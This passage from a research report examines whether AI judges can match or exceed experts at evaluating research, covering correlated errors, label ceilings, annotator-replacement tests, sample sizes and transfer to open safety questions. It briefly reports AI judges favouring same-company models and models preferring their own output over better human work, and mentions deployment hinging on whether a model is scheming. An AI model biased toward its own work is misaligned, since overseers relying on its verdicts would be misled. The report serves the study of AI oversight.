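The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test were right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If this continues, panels of better models will be more accurate, but their agreement will be less informative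 about the errors that remain.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When judges are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for much of the apparent correlation between their errors, because good judges would all disagree with the same wrong labels.

Panels whose judges make correlated errors can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Unanimity is also weaker evidence when judges share errors. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

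Human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's tasks, more than models did. But Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so any mistake most of them shared counted as a right answer. The comparison therefore can't show whether people share fewer biases than models. None of these studies tested research judgment, and nobody can directly measure correlated errors on open safety questions without an answer key.

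### Whether later work would catch the mistakes

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that human science has the same flaws and progresses anyway. Pfau, a co-author, answers that individual scientists don't need great judgment because different groups make different mistakes and correct one another. That process would weaken if a few closely related models did most of the research. How much is unclear, since human safety researchers also share funders, training programmes and assumptions. If human judgment on these questions is systematically flawed, approval can't certify research done entirely by people either. The argument counts against automation in particular only if AI errors are harder to find than human ones.

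In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. He expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher. If models lack taste, they could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. He admits that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, but thinks automation can get far without such progress.

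Replication would catch bugs and lucky results. But if the replications all share an assumption with the original, they only add papers to the right-hand column of the table above. Repeating the work with a different method would be more useful. Being able to read the work doesn't guarantee that people will notice a mistaken assumption either, since physicists could read one another's papers about the aether and still believed it existed.

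Leike also expects models to improve gradually, which would let developers adapt their safeguards. Many mistakes might then show up in models too weak to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that show up only once a model is powerful enough to make them catastrophic.

Flawed research does not have to cause overconfidence either. A developer that knows some AI-written papers are wrong can give them all less weight, which would mainly slow progress. But it also has to allow for how the papers depend on one another. If 100 papers all shared one doubtful assumption, counting each as half a paper would still leave the developer far too confident.

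### What a flawed measure can still show

A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier. Similarly, Mao found that three AI judges often gave different labels but never reversed the expected order in any comparison between systems that write research questions. Each judge checked four comparisons. They confirmed the expected order in nine of the twelve cases and found a tie in the other three.

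This works when the bias affects both candidates about equally, which the reviewers' preference for polished writing does not. Kim and colleagues found an uneven bias when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their answers wrong when they were right and it was not. A flawed judge is therefore least able to recognise a model whose judgment is better than its own.

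A correct ranking is enough for a developer to choose between two training methods, but not to decide whether to deploy a model. That decision depends on how likely the model is to be scheming, and the safer of two models may still be too dangerous.

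## What it would mean to match or exceed experts who disagree

A developer might let an AI judge research without human approval if the AI matched or exceeded the experts. When the experts disagree, "matched or exceeded" can refer to four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about the AI | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another | Verdicts from the AI and at least two experts on the same items, comparing the AI with one expert at a time |
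| It could replace a member of a panel unnoticed | A panel of at least three, and a test of whether swapping in the AI changes the panel's agreement by more than a margin fixed beforehand |
| It predicts the panel's consensus better than a member does | A panel of at least three, with the consensus recalculated each time to leave out the member being compared |
| It is right more often than the experts | Correct answers that don't come from the experts |

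Only the last claim is about being right. An AI with the views of a typical physicist of 1880 could have agreed with other physicists about the aether, passed as one of them on a panel, and predicted their consensus, and still been wrong about how light travels.

### The label ceiling

Under strong assumptions, agreement between experts does show how often they are right. Suppose two experts choose between two proposals, one of which really is better. Each is right with probability *p*, and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

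agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and therefore

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If an examiner uses one expert's verdicts as labels, a second, equally good expert will match those labels as often as the two experts agree. A perfect judge will match them as often as the first expert is right, and this rate is the label ceiling.

| Agreement between experts, and score of a peer | How often each is right, and score of a perfect judge | Difference |
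|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 9 points |
| 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 77% | 87% | 10 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

On the experts' labels, a perfect judge would score at most 12.5 points higher than a peer, so a judge far better than the experts would look only slightly better. Below the experts' level, differences in scores also understate differences in accuracy. If these assumptions held for TASTE, where researchers scored 77% and the best model 60%, the researchers would be right 87% of the time and the model 64%.

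The calculation fails without independence. Suppose each expert follows the view that prevails in the field 87% of the time and departs from it independently otherwise. Two experts will still agree 77% of the time. But if the prevailing view is right on only 60% of the pairs, the results are very different:

| Judge | How often it is right | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 57% | 77% |
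| An AI that always gives the prevailing view | 60% | 87% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 57% |

The AI that repeats the prevailing view reaches the supposed ceiling, while the perfect judge looks much worse than a peer.

If we assume nothing about how two experts' errors are related, 77% agreement means only that their average accuracy is between 11.5% and 88.5%. It would be 88.5% if they were right whenever they agreed, and 11.5% if they were wrong whenever they agreed. At 53% agreement, the limits are 23.5% and 76.5%. Low agreement therefore proves that experts can't be very accurate on average, but high agreement doesn't prove that they are. These limits also assume that one proposal really is better, which may not be true when researchers disagree because they value different things.

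A small study shows how much depends on these assumptions. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate-level training, mostly in computer science or AI, compared AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. Two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time on average, while an AI judge, GPT-5.5, matched individual verdicts 68% of the time. If errors were independent, each person would be right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. But the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. At 54%, the AI would be right only 60% of the time, and 80% is higher than even a perfect judge could score. The errors might also not be independent, since the AI may share the participants' bias toward certain kinds of writing. The study is therefore modest evidence that the AI predicts the consensus well, and hardly any evidence that it is right more often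 than individual participants.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal way to decide whether an AI can stand in for human judges. It works as follows:

1. At least three experts judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and so does the AI.
2. The examiner leaves out one expert. For each item, the examiner measures how well the AI agrees with the remaining experts and how well the left-out expert does.
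3. The examiner calculates the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the left-out expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
4. The examiner subtracts an allowance from the expert's share, because the AI is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for online crowd workers. The AI beats the expert if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
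5. The examiner repeats this for every expert and corrects for having run several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the AI agrees with the other experts more closely than the left-out expert does on 10 of 100 items, less closely on 16, and equally on 74. Ties count for both, so the AI's share is 84% and the expert's is 90%. The allowance reduces the expert's share to 70%, so the AI wins. It can pass the whole test while doing a little worse than every expert on the panel.

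Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten sets of human judgments with six models, including GPT-4o. At least one model passed on nine of the ten sets, but success varied widely within them. When describing photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An AI that passes on a reviewer's overall score could likewise fail on importance or soundness, so each criterion needs its own test.

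An AI can also pass by favoring the verdict that experts give most often. In one set of news summaries, experts gave 89% the top mark for consistency with the original article. Mistral, one of the weakest models, passed on this criterion mainly because it also gave top marks most of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a program that always gave the top mark would pass, and suggest giving more weight to the rarer verdicts.

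They also proved that the best possible judge under their test always gives the panel's majority view for verdicts and the panel's average for numerical scores. The test therefore measures how well an AI predicts the consensus, and an AI would lose marks whenever it was right and the majority was wrong.

### Passing because the panel disagrees

In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) used the test in October 2026 to find out whether two AI judges could check medical answers, but did not accept a pass without question. They work for Redpine, which sells AI systems access to scientific papers. Three experts with PhDs and the two judges decided whether each answer stated, contradicted or left out the facts it should contain. Both judges outperformed all three experts. The judges also agreed more closely with individual experts (average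 kappas of 0.59 and 0.55) than the experts did with one another (0.48).

Before the experts began labelling, Dorm and Vesterbacka set a minimum for agreement within the panel. Krippendorff's alpha had to reach 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact and 0.667 on the three-way verdict. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore declined to call either judge adequate, noting that the test becomes easier the more a panel disagrees. They described the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

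A simple case shows why they are right. With three experts and two options, the two remaining experts either agree or split. If they split, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the AI and the left-out expert tie. The more often the experts split, the fewer items can reveal a bad judge. For an AI that flips a coin, the shortfall in step 4 works out as

shortfall = agreement between experts − 50%

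At 77% agreement, the coin fails because it falls 27 points short, more than the allowance of 20. At 53%, the level in TASTE before discussion, it falls only three points short and would usually pass with 100 items. With the allowance for experts, a coin will pass in the long run whenever the experts agree less than 70% of the time, which is a kappa below 0.4. Most of the reviewer panels described earlier in this report fall below that.

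Calderon and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that disagreement also makes the comparisons noisier, which can stop a good AI from passing, and that a weak panel is easier to beat. They advise researchers to report the panel's agreement, use an allowance below 0.1 when agreement is low, and collect more items. This advice helps, but collecting more items also makes the coin more likely to pass. At 53% agreement, the coin would still pass with an allowance of 0.1 and a few hundred items.

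### Putting the AI on the panel

Another method is to replace one expert in a group with the AI and see how agreement changes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the alternative annotator test, draws three human verdicts on each item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human ones. It repeats this many times with different samples. The AI passes if the researchers can be confident that disagreement has risen by no more than a tenth. Different experts can judge different items, which suits research proposals because few people have time to read them all.

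This version is harder for a coin to pass. Two of the three pairs on a mixed panel include the AI, so a coin in the AI's place removes about two-thirds of the panel's agreement above chance. If the panel's agreement is 0.33, it falls by 0.22, and the coin fails because the allowed fall is a tenth of the disagreement, or 0.07. If agreement is 0.06, it falls by 0.04 and the allowed fall is 0.09, so the coin can pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random AI passed only when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend the test only for panels whose agreement is at least 0.2. Of the sets they examined, those in which people chose the better of two AI outputs most resemble choosing between proposals, and most of those had agreement below 0.2.

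Across 20 sets of judgments, models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 when each could use its best prompt. One set consisted of labelled photographs, so Omar and colleagues could check the result against correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is good evidence that the test works where people are right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the AI shares with the panel.

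An AI can also pass by siding with the majority faction. Four models passed on a set of judgments about whether chatbot conversations were safe. When Omar and colleagues required them to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only one did. The same check would apply to safety researchers, grouped by school of thought. If most of the panel favours one research agenda, an AI that shares the minority's view will rarely pass, whichever side is right.

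An AI that raises the panel's agreement is also noticeable, and agreement rose in 49 of the 71 passing cases. Researchers who want to preserve the variety of human opinion can use a stricter version of the test from Omar and colleagues, which such an AI fails.

Adding a model to a group of experts can show how it affects their agreement, but the result is easy to overstate. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), three experts answered structured questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer, and the researchers added one model at a time to the group. Adding GPT-5 left overall agreement about the same. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it, largely because Gemini rated the papers' evidence more generously than the experts did. Agreement was higher among the models than among the experts.

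The researchers concluded that GPT-5 was indistinguishable from the experts after testing for a difference and finding none. With 24 papers, that may only mean that the study was too small. To show that an AI is as good as an expert, they would have had to rule out that it was worse by more than a stated margin. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34 for the experts' multiple-choice answers. The researchers dropped it in favour of raw match rates because at least two of the three experts had given the same answer 92% of the time, but raw match rates include agreement by chance.

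Researchers can also pass these tests by trying often enough. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) studies models that grade students' work, with about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each grading criterion. At least one combination passed the alternative annotator test for 87% of the criteria, but only 42% of all the combinations passed. If 56 useless combinations each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 94% of the time. The paper rightly presents the 87% as the upper limit of what is possible. An examiner who wanted to use the winning combination would have to test it again on new items.

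### What filtering for agreement removes

When a panel disagrees too much for any of these tests, the obvious remedy is to keep only the items on which it agrees. In an invented example, 40 of 100 pairs of proposals are clear and 60 are contested. Experts are right 95% of the time on the clear pairs and 65% on the contested ones, and their errors are independent. An AI is as accurate as the experts on the clear pairs but guesses on the contested ones. The examiner keeps only the pairs on which four experts all agree.

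| | All pairs | Pairs with a unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 100 | 44 |
| Contested pairs among them | 60 | 12 |
| Labels that are right | 77% (one expert) | 98% (the panel) |
| Score of another expert | 77% | 87% |
| Score of the AI | 68% | 83% |

The scores for all pairs are measured against the truth, and those for the filtered pairs against the panel's labels. Filtering makes the labels far better, but it also removes four-fifths of the contested pairs. The test then mostly covers pairs on which experts agree, even though it was meant to measure how the AI judges when they disagree. Filtering also shrinks the AI's deficit from nine points to about three, and it would shrink a lead in the same way if the AI were better than the experts on contested pairs.

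TASTE's filters have this drawback too. Clean labels are still useful for ruling out an AI that fails on easy cases, but a good score is not evidence about the hard ones.

An examiner can also report what the filter removed. Wang and colleagues, who ranked four models by the quality of their research proposals, had an AI judge compare each pair of proposals in both orders. It picked the same winner both times in 950 of 1,200 comparisons, and only these counted towards the ranking. They checked whether the other 250 could have changed the result. Counting them as ties left the order unchanged. Assigning them in the way most damaging to the ranking could swap neighbouring models but never moved either of the top two below the bottom two. A benchmark of research judgment could likewise report the range of results possible under different answers to the items on which its experts split.

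### How many comparisons it takes

Even with good labels, most tests of research judgment are too small to show that an AI matches experts. TASTE has 92 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. When experts agree with each other 77% of the time, that margin is as large as the difference in score between a peer and a perfect judge.

To show that an AI is not much worse than an expert, an examiner first fixes the largest acceptable deficit, called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose that the expert scores 77%, the AI is in fact equally good, and each judges a separate set of pairs. The examiner accepts a 5% risk of passing an AI whose deficit equals the margin, and wants an 80% chance of passing this one. Then

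pairs per side = 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / margin²

| Deficit to rule out | Pairs per side |
|---|---|
| 15 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 220 |
| 5 points | about 875 |
| 2 points | about 5,500 |

A benchmark with 92 pairs could therefore rule out only deficits of about 15 points or more. The alternative annotator test needs only 50 to 100 items because its allowance for experts is so large.

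The examiner needs fewer pairs if the AI and the expert judge the same ones. If on 20% of the pairs one of them matches the label and the other doesn't, about 500 pairs are enough to rule out a five-point deficit for the AI. The examiner needs more if the same proposals appear in many pairs, as they do in TASTE.

Showing that an AI is better than an expert is also hard when the labels come from another expert. Under the assumptions of the label ceiling, a perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time and a peer of the labeler 77%, a gap of only ten points. Even that gap would take about 240 pairs per side to detect with 80% probability.

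### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

One of the better comparisons uses evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro, with the instructions the human evaluators had received. The model's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating, while the correlation between two human evaluators' ratings was 0.43.

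The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging removes some of the noise in the human ratings. After correcting for this, the correlation between the model and a single evaluator is 0.44, almost the same as between two evaluators. Many reports compare an AI with the experts' average rating, without this correction, and conclude that it agrees with experts better than they agree with one another.

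The separate criteria vary more. The last column below applies the same kind of correction to the published figures.

| Criterion | Two human evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and one evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.33 |

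Relative to people, the model seems to do best on how much a paper advances knowledge and how relevant it is, the criteria closest to research taste. Its ratings may reflect a weak shared opinion that each evaluator expresses noisily. But with 45 papers, chance could explain any of these differences. The human correlation of 0.43 alone has an uncertainty range of 0.13 to 0.66.

The result also depends on the measure. A rank correlation uses only the order of the papers, while an ordinary correlation also reflects how far apart their ratings are. On the ordinary correlation, two human evaluators reached 0.57 with each other, but GPT-5 Pro reached only 0.34 even with the human average. This may be partly because it gave more moderate ratings to papers that people rated very high or very low. Its average rating was also higher, at 81 out of 100 compared with 74 for people. A funder could tolerate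 both tendencies when ranking papers roughly, but not when looking for the few exceptional ones.

Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that the model is comparable to an additional expert rater, without treating the human ratings as the truth. Their evidence supports this for how the model ranks the papers, though with large uncertainty. The papers were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them or discussions of them.

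Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on how fine the distinctions are. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026), several models were good at telling articles that experts had recommended from articles they had not, but struggled to reproduce the experts' finer grades. Human reviewers show the same pattern, so this result is not evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

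### What would settle a claim to exceed experts

Showing that an AI is right more often than experts requires correct answers from outside the panel. Calderon and colleagues adapt their test by replacing the remaining experts' verdicts with the correct answers and setting the allowance to zero, since the AI's low cost is irrelevant to whether it is better. The test then counts how many experts the AI beats. In their example, an AI scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The AI scores above the human average of 60 but beats only one of the three people.

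When items have two options, an examiner comparing an AI with an expert needs the correct answers only where they disagree, because when they agree they are both right or both wrong. If the AI is right in 60% of the disagreements, finding the correct answers to about 195 of them would give an 80% chance of showing that it is better. If they disagree on a quarter of the items, both would have to judge about 780, but researchers would need to run experiments only for the 195 or so on which they disagree.

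The human comparison also has to be strong. The experts need the same information as the AI and enough time to use it. The AI should be compared with their pooled verdict after discussion as well as their individual ones, because a funder could convene a panel. The examiner should choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, keep the contested items in the test, and use outcomes from after the model's knowledge cut-off. Wen and colleagues' comparison of a fine-tuned system with experts was the right kind of test, but it used only 45 pairs, which is far too few.

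Klotzbücher and colleagues point to a future test of this sort. GPT-5 Pro and the human evaluators both predicted which tier of journal each paper would reach, and as the unpublished papers come out, we can see whose predictions were closer. Klotzbücher and colleagues note that this concerns where papers appear, not how good they are.

Nobody has answers to open safety questions that have been verified independently of expert opinion, so no amount of agreement with experts can establish that an AI exceeds them on those questions. An examiner could collect the questions on which the AI and a panel of experts differ, then show new experts the reasons on both sides, written in a uniform style and without saying which came from the AI. If the new experts repeatedly sided with the AI, the AI would probably be noticing considerations that the first panel had missed and would have accepted. But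 the new experts may share the first panel's errors, and an AI that argued more persuasively could win without being right.

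## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over to open ones

An AI that predicts experimental results better than researchers do might also judge open safety questions better. Examiners can measure the first ability but not the second, so they need to know whether skill carries over from one to the other.

Some people expect that training models on a wider range of tasks with checkable answers will also make them better at tasks without them. Models already write well, for example, although good writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this success probably comes from human feedback, which is reliable for writing but unreliable on the hardest safety tasks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post, describes a common sceptical argument. It takes a long time to learn how much a research idea mattered, and even peer reviewers often can't tell. According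 to this argument, AI judges, human preferences and simulated research therefore can't replace the missing feedback.

### True tasks and training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which a developer wants an agent to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests.

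Skill on checkable questions might carry over to open ones because both require predicting how models behave, and an agent that has learned to predict the results of existing tests may have worked out what drives that behaviour. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent could predict their results very well and still design experiments that a dishonest model would pass.

The developer has to measure performance on the true task to find out whether training on the proxy has helped, but if it could do that, it would hardly need the proxy. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict when skill will carry over, or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task. Neither is available yet, so the evidence has to come from tests that differ in how easy their answers are to check.

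### Hiding the score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment. It gave models eight AI research problems, such as improving the data used to train a language model. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model's compute multiplier is 2 if it matches that attempt's result in half the computing time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

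In the main test, models and experts could see how well each solution scored on practice data. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a second version in which they withheld this score and did not say how they would calculate the final score.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

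Hiding the score cut both models' multipliers by half or slightly more. But Opus 5 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the models could see the score, and more than nine times as efficient when they couldn't. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have carried over in full.

With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison between the models is just as uncertain. The experts had seen their scores, so the figures in the last column can't show that a model does worse than a person who hadn't. Unlike open safety questions, the problems also had a definite score, even though the models couldn't see it.

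Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck. Scoring every solution can hide this weakness, because a researcher who misreads one result will soon see the next, but on an open question the mistake could go uncorrected.

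### Whether the same models lead on different tests

If research judgment were one general skill, models that did well on one test of it should do well on others. LMCA, in which models rate arguments, gives this idea some support. Cooper and colleagues plotted the scores of models that were their company's most capable at release, and newer models scored steadily higher. Developers presumably did not train these models to match the LMCA ratings, so general progress seems to have made them better at judging arguments. But the link is loose, since Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each lead their own company's models on many other benchmarks, but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, of which LMCA is the largest part.

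Models trained to predict research results have also kept some of their skill on unfamiliar material. Wen and colleagues' system picked the winner in 63.6% of the 33 unpublished pairs. The small model trained on leaderboards beat random guessing in new fields, but it did not beat an untrained model.

Comparing the leading models seems to count against a general skill:

| Test | Opus models | Fable models |
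|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | Opus 5: 73.6, the highest score | Fable 5: lower |
| TASTE | Opus 5: 51%, close to chance | Fable 5: 60%, the highest score |
| TasteVal | Opus 5.5: 2.3, the highest multiplier | Fable 5.1: about 1.7 |

The reversal between the first two rows is weak evidence. TASTE has 92 pairs, so the nine-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 amounts to about eight pairs, which chance could easily explain. Fable 5's index score also includes some answers from Opus 5, which Cooper and colleagues used wherever Fable 5 refused to respond.

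The TASTE scores of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested are spread about as widely as guessing would produce. If most of the differences between models are noise, their TASTE scores can't correlate strongly with anything. For example, if the TASTE scores had a reliability of 0.2 and the index scores had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation would be only √(0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.42, even if both tests measured the same skill.

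Scores also depend on the prompt. Opus 5's score ranged from 35%, when it saw examples of researchers' ratings without the rating instructions, to 62%, when it gave its own preference. A ranking based on any one of these prompts is weak evidence about judgment in general.

The gap between Opus 5 and the researchers is more certain. Opus 5's 51% has a margin of error of ten points, which still leaves it well below the researchers' 77%. A model can therefore lead on judging arguments and still fail to predict which proposals researchers prefer. The two tasks may need different skills, or the model may weigh novelty and importance differently from those researchers.

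Skill can also fail to carry over between related parts of research. Kanke found that agents were worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at devising them. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, AI-written proposals cited as diverse a range of literature as researchers did and took up the same tasks and methods, but rarely arrived at the researchers' concrete approaches.

Newer results have weakened another argument against transfer. Extra reasoning helps models greatly in mathematics and programming, but it did not help the models of 2025 on LMCA, which suggested that they had nothing useful to think about on such questions. Since then, extra reasoning has helped Fable 5 on TASTE, though only by about eleven pairs, and Opus 5's multiplier in TasteVal rose with the amount of reasoning it did between experiments.

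### Judgment in longer work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026 that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, a finding Cooper and colleagues cite. METR also reported that agents were exceptionally strong on problems where they could try many approaches and easily check their progress. We would expect this pattern if skill on checkable questions did not carry over well to open ones. However, the comparison with experts combines judgment with reliability, and an agent can fail a long task through carelessness even if it knows what is worth doing. The agents METR tested are also old by now. On TasteVal, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though its tasks are the easily scored kind at which METR already found agents strong.

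More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when held to the standards Epoch applies to people. The tasks included planning research projects, but also graphic design. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), covered six models and found that none met the standard for an employee.

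Models that do about equally well on mostly checkable questions can still differ on work tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the work tasks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious fault in a judge that has to choose between AI and human proposals.

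These results come from a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff set the standard and graded the work. A different selection of tasks could change the 17-point gap considerably. Still, picking out the key findings is close to what a safety assessment requires, and no short benchmark of two-choice questions tests it.

### Training towards a benchmark

The same uncertainty affects what a benchmark such as TASTE is good for. When Baig and colleagues announced it online, a critic said it sounded almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could train its models to do well on. On this view, work meant to improve safety research would also speed up research that makes AI more powerful.

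One of the creators of TASTE replied that training towards one benchmark of this type may not help much with others, since models would probably be much stronger already if it did. The creator also distinguished judgment about easily verified results from judgment about hard-to-verify ones, and safety research from capabilities research. Developers will build tests of easily verified research anyway, because those are cheaper to make and scale up. The main use of TASTE is to show how good models are at research that is harder to verify.

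The argument that models would already be stronger depends on the assumption that developers have tried. Few benchmarks of this type exist, and TASTE dates from 2026. The argument also undercuts the case for TASTE, because if skill doesn't carry over, training on the benchmark will do little for safety research beyond ranking similar proposals. But if skill carries over easily, the critic has a point, since the training could also advance capabilities research. TASTE would help safety in particular only if skill carried over to other safety questions but much less to capabilities research, and nobody has tested this.

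The creator conceded that the risk grows with the number of such benchmarks. A developer with many of them could train on some, test on the others and keep the methods whose gains carry over. Doing so would give the developer both good evidence of transfer and a way to produce it.

Developers probably use a small benchmark to choose between ways of training a model. Suppose a developer tries 20 methods that produce equally good judges and keeps the one with the highest TASTE score. If the errors are independent, the winner will score about ten points above its true level by luck alone. The developer could mistake this for better judgment, but the score would probably fall on the next test.

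### Stand-ins for open questions

Bowkis and colleagues recommend studying transfer with tasks that resemble open questions but have answers the examiner can obtain, so that the open questions themselves don't have to be solved. They suggest two sources of such tasks.

Some tasks are easy to check with specialist knowledge but hard to check without it. For instance, someone without training in statistics could use an AI to judge whether a complicated analysis supports its conclusion, and a statistician could then grade the verdict. This comparison tests whether a method of supervision helps people judge work beyond their own ability. But it treats the specialist as right, so it can't reveal errors that all specialists share. Non-specialists also go wrong mostly because they lack knowledge that somebody else has, whereas nobody has the knowledge needed to answer an open safety question.

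The other source is finished research that appeared after the model's knowledge cut-off, so it can't have been in the training data. An examiner could give the model the notes, code and drafts from the first half of a project and compare its next decisions with the researchers' decisions and the eventual result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, because more research has appeared since their training ended. Researchers could train these models on different proxies and see which one most improves performance on the finished projects.

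Finished research is a biased sample of research because projects that end without a clear answer rarely lead to a published result. Those projects most resemble open questions.

### A backtest in astronomy

Mao tests an AI system's research questions against later papers, and calls this historical backtesting, after the way investors test trading strategies on past data. The system reads only papers published up to a chosen date and writes its questions, which nobody may edit afterwards. For each question, a search tool finds the eight most similar later papers. An AI judge then decides from their abstracts whether the field answered the question, made progress on it, raised it independently or ignored it. The judge also records whether the later papers refuted the question's premise.

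The first trial used ten questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, written from papers published before 2021. One concerned a well-known finding that the planet HD 209458b has unusually little water vapour. The question was whether comparing independent methods would show that the planet really has so little water or that the analysis had produced the result. By 2025, three independent analyses had made this comparison and found a normal amount of water.

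People who knew the later literature edited the questions before Mao froze them, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. The system's original version assumed the water level was low. An editor turned that assumption into an open question, and without that edit the later result could not have counted as refuting the premise.

All ten questions received some attention from later researchers. Mao then ran a larger test with 125 questions from each of several methods, and two of the three conclusions from the small trial did not survive. These are some of the results, with GPT-4.1 as both the model that wrote questions and the judge:

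| How the questions arose | Received attention | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Model asked for the most valuable questions | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Template applied to pairs of conflicting papers | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Model phrasing the same conflicts as questions | 74% | 39% | 13% |

When a model was asked directly for good questions, its questions received more attention than those from any other method, but the field answered them hardly more often than questions based on random papers. The model's questions were broad, and only 5% named a particular planet or other object. An examiner's choice of method would therefore depend on whether they measured attention or answers.

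Neither measure is clearly right. Mao points out that a sharp either/or question is easier to settle, which may explain part of the 39%. In safety research, a measure that favours questions the field can settle within a few years could lead a judge to overlook the important open ones.

Mao also checked whether the model was remembering the later papers instead of anticipating them. When the model wrote questions from literature up to 2010, 2015 or 2020, all within its training period, researchers later answered 15% of them. When the later papers postdated its training, the figure was 16%. Memory therefore doesn't seem to have helped much, but the 16% comes from 50 questions and has a margin of error of about ten points.

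### Agreeing that a question has been answered

Deciding what had happened to each question was harder. The two human annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, and they chose the same label for fewer than half of the 90 questions, even with written procedures and worked examples. On the 31 questions about which the professional annotator felt most confident, agreement with the AI judge was no better.

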